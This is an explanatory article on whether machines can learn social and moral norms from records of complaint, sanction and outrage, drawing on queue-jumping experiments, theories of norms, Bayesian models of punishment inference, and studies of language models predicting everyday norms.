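# Learning moral norms from records of complaint and outrage

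## What would it mean to learn norms from complaint?

Every human group has norms, which are shared rules about what people should or shouldn't do in a situation. Members uphold these rules by approving of some conduct and objecting to other conduct. People record many of their objections when they post about rude neighbours, vote on who was at fault in a stranger's quarrel, report comments to moderators, file complaints or go to court. Learning norms from complaint means giving a machine this record and having it infer the rules behind the objections, much as a newcomer to a country learns local manners partly from being scolded.

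The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on artificial intelligence, raised this idea in his April 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (Russell, 2017). He proposed machines whose only objective is to realise human values, which start out uncertain what those values are and learn about them mainly by observing people's choices. Near the end, he said he was optimistic because machines will read everything people have ever written, and most of it is about "human beings doing things and other people getting upset about it", which provides a massive amount of data to learn from. He spent about ten seconds on this point and did not explain how a machine would infer a moral rule from people getting upset.

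Russell had made a broader version of the point two years earlier. In a 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine, *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer*, he described books, films and the web as a resource on human actions and on attitudes to those actions: "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why". His 2017 version left out the medals, and with them the evidence from approval. The "why" matters too, because a list of prisoners would teach a machine very little unless the list also included what each of them had done.

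In the question period after his TED talk, Russell cautioned that books are a biased source. Chris Anderson, the head of TED, had asked what would stop a very intelligent robot from rewriting its own goals. Russell replied that the robot would grow more certain about human objectives as it became more correct, because its designers would build it to interpret the evidence properly. It would understand, for example, that "books are very biased in the evidence they contain", since their subjects are kings, princes and elite white men. So he expects the learner to notice the bias and allow for it. That is a lot to expect, because a machine needs some information about the missing people to correct for their absence, and a chronicle of kings holds little about anyone else.

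His example also concerns only whose deeds get into books. The people who object to those deeds have faults too. The slides for another talk, Russell's *AI: The Story So Far*, cite vast evidence of human behaviour and of attitudes towards it, and a few lines later describe humans as nasty, irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

### A man jumps a queue

One small example is enough to define the terms. A dozen people are queuing for train tickets. A man walks up and steps in ahead of the fourth person, and a woman further back tells him that the queue starts behind her.

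The *norm* here is that people take their turn in the order they arrived. Setman and Kelly (2020), in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, describe norms as the social rules that define what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden for members of a community. Their examples range from the ban on theft to how close to stand to someone in conversation, so the word covers both morals and manners, and queue-jumping falls somewhere between the two.

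Researchers also distinguish between descriptive and injunctive norms. A *descriptive norm* is what people in a group commonly do, and an *injunctive norm* is what they approve or disapprove of. Most travellers at this station wait in line (descriptive) and mind when someone does not (injunctive). Some researchers define both as beliefs. The think tank Hot or Cool, for example, defines a descriptive norm as what a person thinks most people do, and an injunctive norm as what a person thinks others expect. The two sets of definitions differ little at a ticket office, but they differ more where people misjudge one another. A machine that reads complaints learns about the disapproval itself rather than anyone's guess about it.

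The woman's remark is a *sanction*, meaning any act that shows approval or disapproval of conduct, from a frown to a prison sentence. Thanking someone for going to the back would also count, but "sanction" here means disapproval unless stated otherwise. Her remark is also a *complaint*, an expressed objection to someone's conduct. She complained to the man himself, but she could have complained to an audience, by posting about him that evening, or to an authority, by writing to the railway company.

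A *grievance* is a person's belief that they have been wronged, whether or not they voice it. The fourth person in line may have one and keep quiet. *Moral outrage* is anger mixed with disgust at a perceived violation of a moral norm. The woman may object without feeling outrage, and someone who reads her post in another country may feel a lot of it without having lost a place in any queue. None of these states or acts guarantees the others, and a machine has access only to *the record*, which is the expressed disapproval that somebody wrote down and kept.

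### Where the objections end up

The same incident can enter the record in several forms, and each has its own writer, its own addressee and its own gaps.

| Kind of record | How the queue-jumper might appear | Who writes, and to whom | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| General text (novels, news, blogs, posts) | The woman describes him in a blog post | Anyone with the habit of writing, to readers who mostly were not there | His side of it, and all the queues in which nothing happened |
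| Forum verdicts | He asks the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole (AITA) whether he was wrong to push in when his train was about to leave | One party to a conflict, to strangers who vote on who was at fault | The other party's account, and conflicts that nobody cares to submit |
| Moderation removals | A commenter calls him something foul, and a moderator deletes the comment | A moderator or an automatic filter, on behalf of a platform | Often the deleted words, and any breach that nobody spotted or reported |
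| Complaints to authorities | The woman writes to the railway company that its staff watched and did nothing | A person with a grievance, to a body with power to act | People who doubt that writing would help, or do not know where to write |
| Court cases | He shoves her, and a prosecutor charges him with assault | Lawyers and judges, to the parties and to later courts | Whatever the law does not cover, and disputes that the parties settle |

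The man's offence changes from row to row. The railway company can discipline its staff but not a passing traveller, so the woman complains to it about the staff. By the time the matter reaches court, the case is about a shove, and the queue is only background. A model trained only on court judgments would learn a lot about assault but might never learn that people should wait their turn.

General text is by far the largest of these sources and the hardest to use, because the disapproval has to be found in the prose and is sometimes not the writer's own. A novelist, for example, can give an objection to a character whom readers are meant to find ridiculous. Forum verdicts are much easier to use. The votes amount to a label on each story, which is why researchers have built datasets from AITA. A moderation removal is itself a sanction and needs no interpretation of tone, but moderators enforce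 the platform's rules, and users may hold different norms.

### Watching, asking and reading the rules

Behaviour is the obvious alternative to complaint as evidence about norms, though there are two others. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell described inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what someone does and infers their goal. In his example, a household robot sees its owner get up, make coffee and end up happy, and should conclude that people value coffee in the morning. At the ticket office, the same method would reveal that the man wants his ticket sooner, which is true but is not the norm. From everyone else, the program would learn that people stand in line, but also that they mostly face forward, and nobody would mind much if one of them turned round. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Normativity* separates expectations about what people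 "should" do from merely statistical expectations about their behaviour, and frequencies alone supply only the statistical kind.

An observer can do better by watching how people react to a breach. *Do You Challenge Queue-Jumpers and Line-Cutters?* (Dean, 2008) describes an experiment in which Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his obedience studies, sent assistants to push into 129 queues at betting shops, railway stations and other places around New York. Each assistant stepped in between the third and fourth person, said "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here", and stayed until somebody objected or a minute had passed. Somebody reacted in only about half of the cases, even counting dirty looks, and people in the queue physically ejected the intruder in 10%.

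In Milgram's variations on the experiment, the rate of objection rose to 91% when two intruders pushed in together. It fell to 5% when two of his own people stood in the queue between the intruder and the next real customer, although that customer lost a place just the same. The rule did not change between conditions, so a program that measured how strongly people hold a norm by how often they object would have reached very different answers about the same norm in the same city. Milgram's explanations for the silence had little to do with approval. People who challenge an intruder can lose their own place, and a fight disrupts a queue more than some cheating does. Milgram also counted dirty looks as reactions, but these would have left no record for a program to read.

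Researchers can also ask people about norms directly. Marie Helweg-Larsen and Barbara LoMonaco surveyed U2 fans who were queuing overnight for a concert, 238 in Philadelphia and 206 in Atlanta. Jarrett (2008), in *What U2 fans think about queue jumpers*, reports that the fans expected to be just as upset by someone who pushed in behind them as by someone who pushed in ahead, even though an intruder behind wouldn't make them wait longer. Milgram's subjects, by contrast, reacted far more to an intruder directly in front than to one several places ahead. The comparison is rough, since an overnight wait for a favourite band is not an ordinary queue and the two studies varied different distances. Still, it fits the suspicion that surveys pick up disapproval that people would not act on and that would therefore never become a complaint.

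Surveys can also cover conduct that nobody bothers to object to. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used a survey that paired 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or reading in church. 555 Americans each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for each scenario. Its estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's ratings. Three later models were more accurate than between 96% and 99% of the participants.

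This is good evidence that a machine can learn a society's everyday norms largely from text. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the participants gave their own ratings while the model was asked to predict the average. Strimling and colleagues answer that a person who rates appropriateness is already estimating a shared standard, which is plausible but surely incomplete. The models were also trained on far more than complaints, so the result does not show how much of their knowledge came from them. One of GPT-4.5's errors may be a clue. It rated waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3, while the participants rated it 7.7, and hardly anyone has had reason to write about whether that is acceptable.

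Later work suggests the same. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models with a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. On average, the models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They were also poor at identifying which societies disapproved more of ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper, but considerably better for kissing and flirting. Accuracy was higher for behaviours that a larger share of respondents faulted as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss vulgarity more explicitly in text. They call this explanation provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours. Their samples were also mostly students. If they are right, models trained on text best learn the norms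 that people talk about, which need not be the ones that matter most to them.

Written rules are the remaining source. A sign that reads "Queue here" tells the learner directly what to do, and it can go up before anyone has broken the rule. But people never write down most of the norms they live by, and some written rules remain after people no longer want to enforce them. Where pedestrians routinely cross on red and nobody objects, the traffic code is a poor guide to what people mind. Complaints help because they come from people who minded enough to speak. People also complain without being asked, about cases a survey designer might not have thought of, and they often give their reasons.

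Records of complaint are skewed in three ways. People seldom write about norms that others keep, so the record mostly leaves out compliance. Online, platforms and audiences spread outrage further than calmer reactions, so the amount of outrage overstates how many people share it and how strongly they feel it. Some people are also more likely to complain than others, and they sometimes do so strategically, so the record over-represents those who expect to be heard or have something to gain.

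How much this matters depends on what the machine is supposed to learn. If the target is the norm in force in a group, meaning what its members approve and disapprove of, a researcher can check the program's answers against a good survey of the group. If the target is what is right, a survey can't settle the question, because a whole group can sincerely object to conduct that is not wrong, as white passengers did when Black passengers sat in waiting rooms reserved for whites in the segregated American South. Russell had a third target, "values", by which he meant whatever people would prefer their lives to be like. Such preferences can differ from norms, since a traveller may well prefer to be at the front of the queue while disapproving of everyone who pushes in.

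## Why does disapproval tell an observer anything about a norm?

When a woman at a station tells a man that the queue starts behind her, a visitor who has never seen a queue learns something, but cannot easily tell whether she is voicing a rule that everyone there shares or is just in a bad mood. How much her remark reveals depends partly on what a norm is, and theorists disagree about that.

### Is disapproval part of the norm?

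Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, include disapproval in their definition of a norm. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* calls behaviour normative when a "generically scoped conventional pattern of sanctioning" encourages it or discourages the alternative. A convention is something people do because others did it before, and they would do something else if others had. It has generic scope when it holds among a large group of strangers, and narrow scope when it belongs to a family or a circle of friends. So waiting in turn is a norm at the station if strangers there habitually disapprove of pushing in, or approve of waiting, and if they picked up that habit from one another.

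In a follow-up, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) describe how a sanction affects someone who sees it. They model a person as something like a language model, which acts by answering the question of what a person like them does in a situation like this one. Suppose a traveller is more likely to push into a queue than to walk to the back. A sanction is information from other people that makes walking to the back the more likely act. The traveller need not be the target. In Leibo and colleagues' example, someone remarks to a friend that the prime minister has behaved inappropriately. The prime minister presumably never hears the remark, but it slightly changes the friend's idea of how prime ministers should behave. Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers adopt a population's norms by observing sanctions of this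 kind.

They contrast this with theories in which people maximise a reward and sanctions work by changing the payoffs. If a scolding were only a penalty, a bystander would learn how large the penalty is for pushing into a queue, but not whether people think it is wrong.

The theory also helps explain why a learner needs other people's reactions. The content of norms is largely arbitrary, so nobody can work them out by reasoning alone. Many are also implicit, meaning that people agree about particular cases but can't state the rule. For example, no sign or statute covers how close to stand to someone in conversation, but people complain about the man who stood too close, and a learner with enough of these complaints could work out roughly where the line is.

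In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms in terms of people's expectations. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it provided they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that the others might punish them for breaking it. Because the preference is conditional, a traveller who queues at home may push in without guilt in a city where he thinks nobody queues.

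The two accounts treat complaints as different kinds of evidence. If a norm is a pattern of sanctioning, a complaint can be part of the norm, and the record is a sample of what the machine is trying to learn. The remaining questions are whether the record is representative and whether the complaints form a shared pattern or come from a few irritable people.

Silence is a problem for this view, since people in Milgram's queues often let an intruder in without a word, and the norm had surely not lapsed each time. Leibo and colleagues have a possible reply, because they also write in their 2026 paper that a norm requires enough people to *classify* behaviour as appropriate or inappropriate in the same way, and people can do that silently. But this reply locates the norm in people's judgements rather than in their acts of sanctioning, which makes the record of complaints only indirect evidence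 of the norm.

On Bicchieri's account, disapproval is indirect evidence of a norm. A complaint most directly indicates one person's view of how others should behave. It doesn't show how many others share that view, or how many people follow the rule. A norm that nearly everyone follows can draw hardly any complaints, while a lone vegetarian can object to every steak in a town where nobody else minds and there is no norm against eating meat. People can also scold others for breaking a rule that they privately dislike, because each of them thinks everyone else insists on it. Their complaints would be fairly good evidence of what they think the group demands, but poor evidence of what they themselves approve of.

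Bicchieri's account is safer for anyone building a learner, because a designer who treats complaints as signs of a norm will at least ask how often norms exist without complaints. A designer who equates the norm with the recorded sanctions has no reason to look for those norms.

### Punishment as a message

Disapproval can teach a bystander only if people see it as more than an unpleasant experience for someone else. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* by separating the harm in a punishment from its message. Many theories treat punishment as a simple incentive, which implies that harmless punishment should not work. In the first of four experiments, people expected harmless but communicative punishments to work as well as harmful ones. In the second, they systematically preferred the harmless kind in some situations.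 The third showed that people readily look for and infer the message in a punishment, and the fourth showed that they expect an offender to learn more when the message is easier to infer.

This matters for records of complaint because most complaints do their targets very little harm. The queue-jumper will probably never see the woman's blog post. On these findings, her post could still teach people something, though it would teach almost nothing if disapproval worked only by hurting. However, the experiments measured what people *expect* punishment to achieve, so they do not establish that a harmless rebuke changes behaviour as much as a painful one.

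People also use punishment to judge acts that they know little about. Bregant, Caruso and Shaw (2020), in *Crime Because Punishment*, ran four experiments with 890 participants and concluded that punishment signals harm and is an effective cue for moral judgment, much as information about social norms is. If people infer harm from punishment, an authority that punishes harmless conduct can lead them to believe the conduct is harmful, and so make the punishment seem justified.

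The form of a sanction may also carry information. Mott and Solomon's *Undoing harm* distinguishes punishments meant to harm the person from those directed at the action, and examines whether the two send different messages. A program that reduced every entry in the record to "someone disapproved" would lose that distinction.

### How little evidence children need

Humans start to connect disapproval with norms early. Köster and Hepach (2024), in *Preverbal infants' understanding of social norms*, showed 11-month-olds animated stories in which two characters did the same thing, such as knocking two balls together. A third character then either copied them or did something different, and the first two either welcomed the newcomer or made an angry noise and turned away. The infants' pupils widened more, a sign of surprise, when the pair rejected a character who had conformed or welcomed one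 who had not. The effect was medium to large (partial η² = 0.18, p = 0.019).

Köster and Hepach also predicted that the infants would look longer at the surprising endings, but the infants did not. The result does not prove that infants think anyone *ought* to conform. They may have learned only that groups tend to be friendly to those who do as the group does. Even that would be useful, since an observer who expects groups to reject deviation can in principle infer from an angry reaction what rule somebody has just broken.

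By the age of three, children will infer a rule without seeing any reaction. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016), an adult took an object and a makeshift tool out of a bag, apparently on a whim, and did something pointless with them once, such as pushing the object along with a stick. Some children watched the adult do this for their benefit, while others saw a stranger do it at a nearby table, either on purpose or by accident with an "Oops!" A puppet that had been asleep then came back and got the same result in a different way. The researchers counted how many children protested, for example by telling the puppet that it should not do it like that. A second experiment used rubbish, including a damaged snail shell and a piece of bark, to remove any remaining hint of a proper method.

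The children still inferred rules and enforced them on the puppet. Schmidt and colleagues call such children "promiscuous normativists". One case was enough because the children already strongly expected there to be a right way to do things. This expectation helps them learn quickly in a world full of rules, but it also leads them to complain about breaches of norms that no group holds. An observer who logged the objections in those daycare centres would have wrongly recorded a rule about how to push a snail shell.

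Children do not always treat disapproval as the better guide when it conflicts with what people do. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* reports that the group's behaviour counted for more than its reaction.

### Judging the act and the punisher together

An adult observer has another problem, because punishments also reveal things about the people who impose them. *What people learn from punishment* (Radkani, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2025) opens with the student protests of spring 2024. When university leaders suspended protesters, some observers concluded that the protests had violated campus norms, and others concluded that the leaders were biased. Radkani and colleagues argue that both groups could have been reasoning in the same way but starting from different beliefs, and they built a mathematical model of that reasoning.

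In the model, the observer imagines how an authority chooses between possible responses to an act, such as doing nothing, punishing mildly and punishing harshly. The authority weighs what each response would mean for itself, how much it would hurt the target, and how well it fits the wrong. The total value, or utility, of a response *r* is

U(r) = b·T(r) + k₁·j·J(r) + k₂·s·S(r)

T(r) is the consequence for the target, which is zero if the authority does nothing and more negative the more severe the punishment. J(r) is how just the response is. S(r) is the consequence for the authority, negative if the response harms them and positive if it benefits them. The authority's motives are bias, b, which runs from −0.5 (wants to hurt the target) to 0.5 (wants to protect the target), and concern for justice, j, and selfishness, s, which each run from 0 to 1. The two k's are constants.

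Justice here means proportion. The model gives each response a harshness score, which depends on the wrongness of the act, w, and on the harm to the target:

h(r) = η₁·w − η₂·T(r) + h₀

The two η's are slopes that Radkani and colleagues estimated from participants' own judgements, and h₀ is a constant. (η₁ has to be negative, because the same punishment seems less harsh when the act was worse.) A score of zero means that the punishment fits the act, a negative score that it is too lenient, and a positive score that it is too harsh. Then

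J(r) = h(r) when h(r) ≤ 0, and J(r) = −γ·h(r) when h(r) ≥ 0

so that J is highest when the punishment is proportionate and falls as the response departs from that in either direction. The constant γ sets how much worse it is to be too harsh than to be too lenient.

The observer assumes that the authority tends to choose the response with the highest utility, but not every time:

P(r | w, b, j, s) ∝ exp(β·U(r))

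The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger β makes the choice more reliable. After seeing the response, the observer runs the calculation backwards with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence:

P(w, b, j, s | r) ∝ P(r | w, b, j, s) · P(w, b, j, s)

The last term is what the observer believed beforehand. The term before it is how likely the authority was to respond this way, for each combination of wrongness and motives, given how the observer thinks each response would affect the target and the authority. Multiplying them gives the observer's new beliefs about all four unknowns. Different unknowns can explain the same response. A harsh punishment could result from a grave wrong or from the authority's dislike of the target, so the more strongly an observer already believes the authority dislikes the target, the less the punishment reveals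 about the wrong.

Radkani and colleagues tested the model in three preregistered online experiments with 358, 535 and 361 American adults. They invented the societies, acts and punishments so that participants would have no existing opinions about them. In one story, Paji finds Tudo "daxing" and can take away all, half or none of Tudo's "jats". Participants rated how wrong the act was, and how just, biased and selfish the authority was, on seven-point scales. They gave these ratings before learning of any response and again for each of the three responses.

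In the first experiment, some stories described an authority that cared about justice and left open whether the act was wrong. In these stories, punishment raised judged wrongness by 1.28 points compared with doing nothing, and harsh punishment raised it by 0.61 points more than mild punishment did. When the story instead said that the authority did not particularly care about justice, the effect of punishing was 0.59 points smaller. The coefficients imply that punishment still raised judged wrongness by about 0.7 points, a little over half as much as before. Participants heavily discounted punishment from a dubious source but still learned something from it, so Radkani and colleagues overstate the result when they write that punishment "failed to communicate wrongness" in this condition.

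When the story had already established that the act was harmless, punishment changed participants' ratings of its wrongness by only about 0.3 points, and they revised their opinion of the authority instead. When they thought an act was wrong, they rated an authority that punished it 2.2 points higher on concern for justice than one that did nothing. When they thought the act was not wrong, punishing it lowered that rating by about 1.5 points.

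The second experiment varied the relationship between the authority and the target. Participants learned somewhat more about wrongness when an authority punished an ally or let a competitor off than when it punished a competitor or let an ally off. The coefficient was 0.27 when the story gave no other information about the authority or the act. It was 0.18, narrowly missing statistical significance, when the story described the authority as just. By the same logic, a complaint about the queue-jumper from his travelling companion would be better evidence than one from a man he had just beaten to the counter. An observer can draw that inference from a record only if it identifies the complainant.

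In the third experiment, punishing either harmed the authority's interests, served them or did neither. Authorities that acted against their own interests seemed less selfish and more just. Whether punishing harmed the authority made no difference to how wrong the act seemed, but the stories had already indicated whether it was wrong, so participants had little to infer. The experiment was therefore a weak test of whether an objection is better evidence of a norm when the objector loses something by making it. A stronger test would be useful because people lose so little by complaining online.

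The model predicted the results well. Radkani and colleagues fitted its constants to the first experiment alone, and its predictions for the other two had an average correlation of 0.87 with the changes in judged wrongness. A simple regression on the harm to the target reached 0.70. The gap was wider for judgements of the authority's concern for justice, where the correlation was 0.77 for the model and 0.45 for the regression. These correlations are based on averages across participants, so they show that the model describes the group well, but not how closely it describes any one person.

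### One punishment, two lessons

Two careful people can draw opposite conclusions from the same punishment, as a simplified example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an authority is either fair or hostile. A fair authority punishes wrong acts 90% of the time and harmless acts 10% of the time, while a hostile one punishes both 90% of the time. Ann thinks daxing is equally likely to be wrong or harmless, and she is 90% sure the authority is fair. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance that daxing is wrong and a 50% chance that the authority is fair.

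They both see the authority punish someone for daxing. By Bayes' rule, Ann should now be 83% confident that daxing is wrong and still 83% confident that the authority is fair. Ben should be 17% confident that daxing is wrong, and his confidence that the authority is fair should drop from 50% to 17%. Neither has made a mistake, but Ann has learned mainly about daxing and Ben mainly about the authority.

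Further punishments widen the gap between Ann's and Ben's beliefs. After four punishments, Ann is 91% confident that daxing is wrong and Ben is 18% confident. Ben would still be at 18% after four hundred, because he has become almost certain that the authority is hostile, and a hostile authority would punish daxing just as often if it were harmless.

Radkani and colleagues saw much the same pattern in a fourth, smaller experiment, in which participants read about an authority harshly punishing daxing on four consecutive days. One group started out believing that daxing was harmful. A second had no information about daxing but believed that the authority cared about justice. By the end, these two groups' average ratings of how wrong daxing was differed by only 0.05 points. A third group started out believing that daxing was harmless, and its final average rating differed from the first group's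 by 2.0 points. The first and third groups had started with no firm views about the authority, but their final ratings of how just it was differed by 1.7 points, so their disagreement about daxing now extended to the authority.

Punishment didn't make people think better of the act in any of the experiments. It doesn't make Ben think better of it either, since his estimate rises slightly. Radkani and colleagues think punishment would fully backfire only if observers believed that the authority gains something by suppressing morally right conduct. Many people believe this about governments they oppose.

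Like Ann and Ben, a program that learns from complaints has to assume something about the people complaining, even if its designers never wrote the assumption down. If it assumes they are all fair, its confidence in the norm will keep rising as complaints accumulate, even when they all come from one hostile source.

The experiments differ from an actual comment thread in ways that may limit how far their results apply. Paji is an authority in an invented society who catches Tudo in the act. Someone complaining online is usually a peer, is often a party to the dispute, and may be the only source for what happened. Radkani and colleagues suggest that future models might distinguish peers from authorities, victims from third parties, and reprimands from punishments. Their experiments also measured only what participants said they believed, and all the participants were English-speaking adults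 in the United States.

The form of the inference probably carries over to complaints, since the equations don't require the punisher to be an authority. The effect sizes are much less likely to carry over, because each one compares an authority that punished with an authority that knew about the act and did nothing, and participants considered both. Readers of a complaint can seldom make that comparison, because people who encountered the same conduct and didn't object did not post about it.

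Complainants can also anticipate how they will look to others. The model in *Modeling punishment as a rational communicative social action* covers punishers who consider what observers will conclude about their values and motives. The woman in the queue might speak up partly to be seen as someone who stands up for fairness. A visitor who suspected this would have to allow for it before drawing any conclusion about queues.

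## How can a program infer a norm from recorded sanctions?

Computer scientists have mostly studied this problem in simulated societies of *agents*, programs that each choose actions in pursuit of a goal. A newcomer has to infer the local norms from what it observes. Researchers can easily check its answer because they usually built the norm into the simulation. The newcomer also gets much more information than it would from a file of complaints.

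### Looking at what came before the scolding

The most direct method is to wait for a sanction and look at the events just before it. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) describes work by Bastin Tony Roy Savarimuthu and others as typical of this approach. The program doesn't need to know the norm in advance, but it does need to recognise a sanction.

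*Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* infers prohibitions with association rule mining, a technique for finding events that often occur together. Shops use it to find products that customers tend to buy together. If most scoldings in a park follow littering, a ban on littering becomes a candidate norm.

Obligations are harder to infer, because people are scolded for failing to do something. Suppose waiters scold customers who leave without tipping. The scolded customers all ordered, ate, paid and left, so a program that looked only at them might conclude that people should not pay. It has to compare them with the customers nobody scolded, who did the same things but tipped between paying and leaving. The program therefore also needs records of meals where nobody was scolded, which a file of complaints does not contain.

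Counting can also leave several candidates tied. If everyone who tipped had also eaten first, "eat, pay and tip" fits the log as well as "tip" does. If an honest agent is available, the program can then ask it which candidate is the real norm.

### Weighing a candidate norm against no norm

Cranefield and colleagues replace the counting with probabilities. Their agents travel between points on a network, and norms require or forbid visits to particular points. The program starts with a list of every norm it can express and calculates the odds of each one against the hypothesis that there are no norms. After each observation it updates the odds:

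new odds = old odds × P(observation | norm) / P(observation | no norms)

An observation consists of the route an agent took and any sanction it received. To interpret a sanction, the program needs three numbers: the probability that somebody notices a breach (p_obs), the probability that they then sanction it (p_sanc), and the probability that somebody punishes the agent for a reason unrelated to any norm, such as malice (p_pun). If the agent has just broken the candidate norm, the probability of a sanction is

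p_pun + (1 − p_pun) · p_obs · p_sanc

and otherwise it is p_pun. Cranefield and colleagues set p_obs and p_sanc to 0.99 and p_pun to 0.01. A breach therefore brings a sanction 98% of the time if the norm exists and 1% of the time if it does not.

To interpret the route, the program assumes that agents comply 99% of the time, choosing at random among the permitted routes, and that the other 1% of the time they choose at random among all routes.

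Suppose a station has four equally good routes to the platform, one of which crosses a lounge. The candidate norm is that travellers should not cross the lounge. With the settings above, each observation multiplies the odds as follows.

| What the program observes | Effect of the reaction | Effect of the route | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A traveller walks around the lounge, and nobody reacts | × 1 | × 1.33 | × 1.33 |
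| A traveller crosses the lounge, and somebody scolds them | × 98 | × 0.01 | × 0.98 |
| A traveller crosses the lounge, and nobody reacts | × 0.02 | × 0.01 | × 0.0002 |

Cranefield and colleagues start every norm at odds of 0.5, meaning it is half as likely as there being no norms. For a norm against crossing a lounge, ten travellers who quietly walk around it raise the odds to about 8.7. One traveller who crosses it and is scolded leaves them at 0.49. The scolding is strong evidence for the norm, but the crossing is about equally strong evidence against it, because the program assumes that 99% of people comply with a norm. If it instead assumed 70% compliance, the same crossing and scolding would raise the odds to about 15. The weight of a complaint therefore depends heavily on how common breaches are, which a file of complaints does not show.

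The assumed rate of sanctioning matters just as much. Counting only the reactions, each breach that nobody sanctions divides the odds that the norm exists by about 50. With these settings, the odds fall in the long run if people react to fewer than about 46% of breaches. In one version of Milgram's queue experiment, people reacted to only 5%, so a program given data from those queues alone would conclude with near certainty that New Yorkers had no norm against pushing in. If the program instead assumed that people sanction half of all breaches, a scolding would still multiply the odds by about 50, but silence would only halve them. Allowing for silence therefore has little downside and prevents some bad mistakes.

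Cranefield and colleagues tested the Bayesian method on a network of 35 points. They measured precision, the share of the learner's chosen routes that complied with the real norms, and recall, the share of compliant routes that the learner would use. When agents broke the norms 1% of the time, 20 observations gave a precision of 65% and a recall of 96%. The method of mining events before sanctions reached a precision of 45% and a recall of 5%. The comparison probably favors the Bayesian method, since the norms were written in its notation, and Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge a possible mismatch. Even so, about a third of its routes broke a real norm.

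It is less clear how much the sanctions helped. Cranefield and colleagues report that observing sanctions improved precision but reduced recall when agents broke the norms 30% of the time. In their conclusion, however, they say that sanctions substantially improved recall.

### When nobody breaks the rule

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, object that learning from sanctions is difficult, "if not impossible", where agents largely comply. If everybody keeps a norm, nobody is sanctioned for breaking it, so a program has no recorded sanctions from which to infer it.

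Their alternative, first presented in 2013, is to learn from what agents avoid. The program has the plans available to the agents. It observes an agent, infers the agent's goal, and generates every other plan that would have achieved it. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never do, going through London may be prohibited. If every traveller visits a place that other plans would have bypassed, visiting it may be obligatory.

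In the basic version, a single breach permanently removes an obligation from the list. Oren and Meneguzzi therefore describe an extension that counts the occasions for and against each possible norm and keeps the norms whose ratio exceeds a threshold. They had not yet evaluated it in detail, and in Cranefield and colleagues' comparison a version of it scored zero on precision and recall after five observations.

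The method also has trouble telling norms from other reasons for behaviour. Travellers may avoid London because it is expensive. If the only roads to a village run through forbidden territory, the village will look forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi reply that this last mistake is harmless, since a compliant agent could not reach the village anyway. That is true for an agent that only wants to avoid punishment, but the program would still be wrong about the norm.

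Sanctions help a program tell norms from personal desires, because people seldom scold a stranger for taking an inconvenient route. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, combined evidence from actions and sanctions in a model of how people infer norms. An actor can comply with a possible norm or not, and a judge who sees a breach can object or stay silent. Each has their own desires, but a norm applies to everyone present, so the model can pool evidence about it from both people.

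Tan and Ong tested the model on 200 Americans with two stories. In one, Bailey leaves a tray on a restaurant table and Casey may ask Bailey to return it. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street. Participants thought a norm against the act was less likely to exist after they saw someone do it, and more likely again after somebody objected. When nobody objected, they thought the norm even less likely.

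The model matched the tray judgements best (a correlation of 0.98) when norms affected behaviour only by changing desires, and the littering judgements best (0.93) when norms also affected behaviour directly. A version without norms still reached 0.94 for the trays, so that story provides little evidence about whether people reason about norms separately from desires. The littering story is the better test because the version without norms reached only 0.77. In both stories, participants also knew which norm they were judging, so they did not have to think of it themselves.

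### Learning a whole set of rules

A real newcomer faces many possible norms at once. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Tan, 2024) gave a learner 68 possible norms. The simulated society had an orchard beside a river, and apples grew more slowly as the river became polluted. Three experienced agents followed up to five norms, such as not taking apples from someone else's territory, cleaning the river when it was more than 30% polluted, and paying the cleaner.

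The learner assumes that everyone else knows the norms, shares them and mostly complies with them. For each possible norm, it calculates how likely the actions it observes would be if the others were planning sensibly under that norm alone, then updates its belief in the norm by Bayes' rule.

The learner can infer a norm even though no agent ever sanctions another. An agent that walks past ripe apples in foreign territory gives up a reward. That would be odd without a norm against picking them, so the learner's belief in the norm rises.

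The learner acquired most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn habits from rewards and punishments need millions. With five norms in force, it found most of the real ones (a recall of 0.83), but its precision was only 0.32, so about two-thirds of the norms it inferred did not exist. For example, it inferred that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% polluted. The agents had cleaned the river so regularly that pollution never rose that high, and the learner treated the absence of such movement as evidence of a ban. Three-year-olds made a similar error when they objected to a new way of pushing a snail shell.

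The learner also missed a real norm. The farmer was supposed to pay the cleaner in apples but had to chase the cleaner around the orchard to do it and often failed, so the learner was only 40% confident that the obligation existed. A complaint from the cleaner would have shown that the farmer owed the payment.

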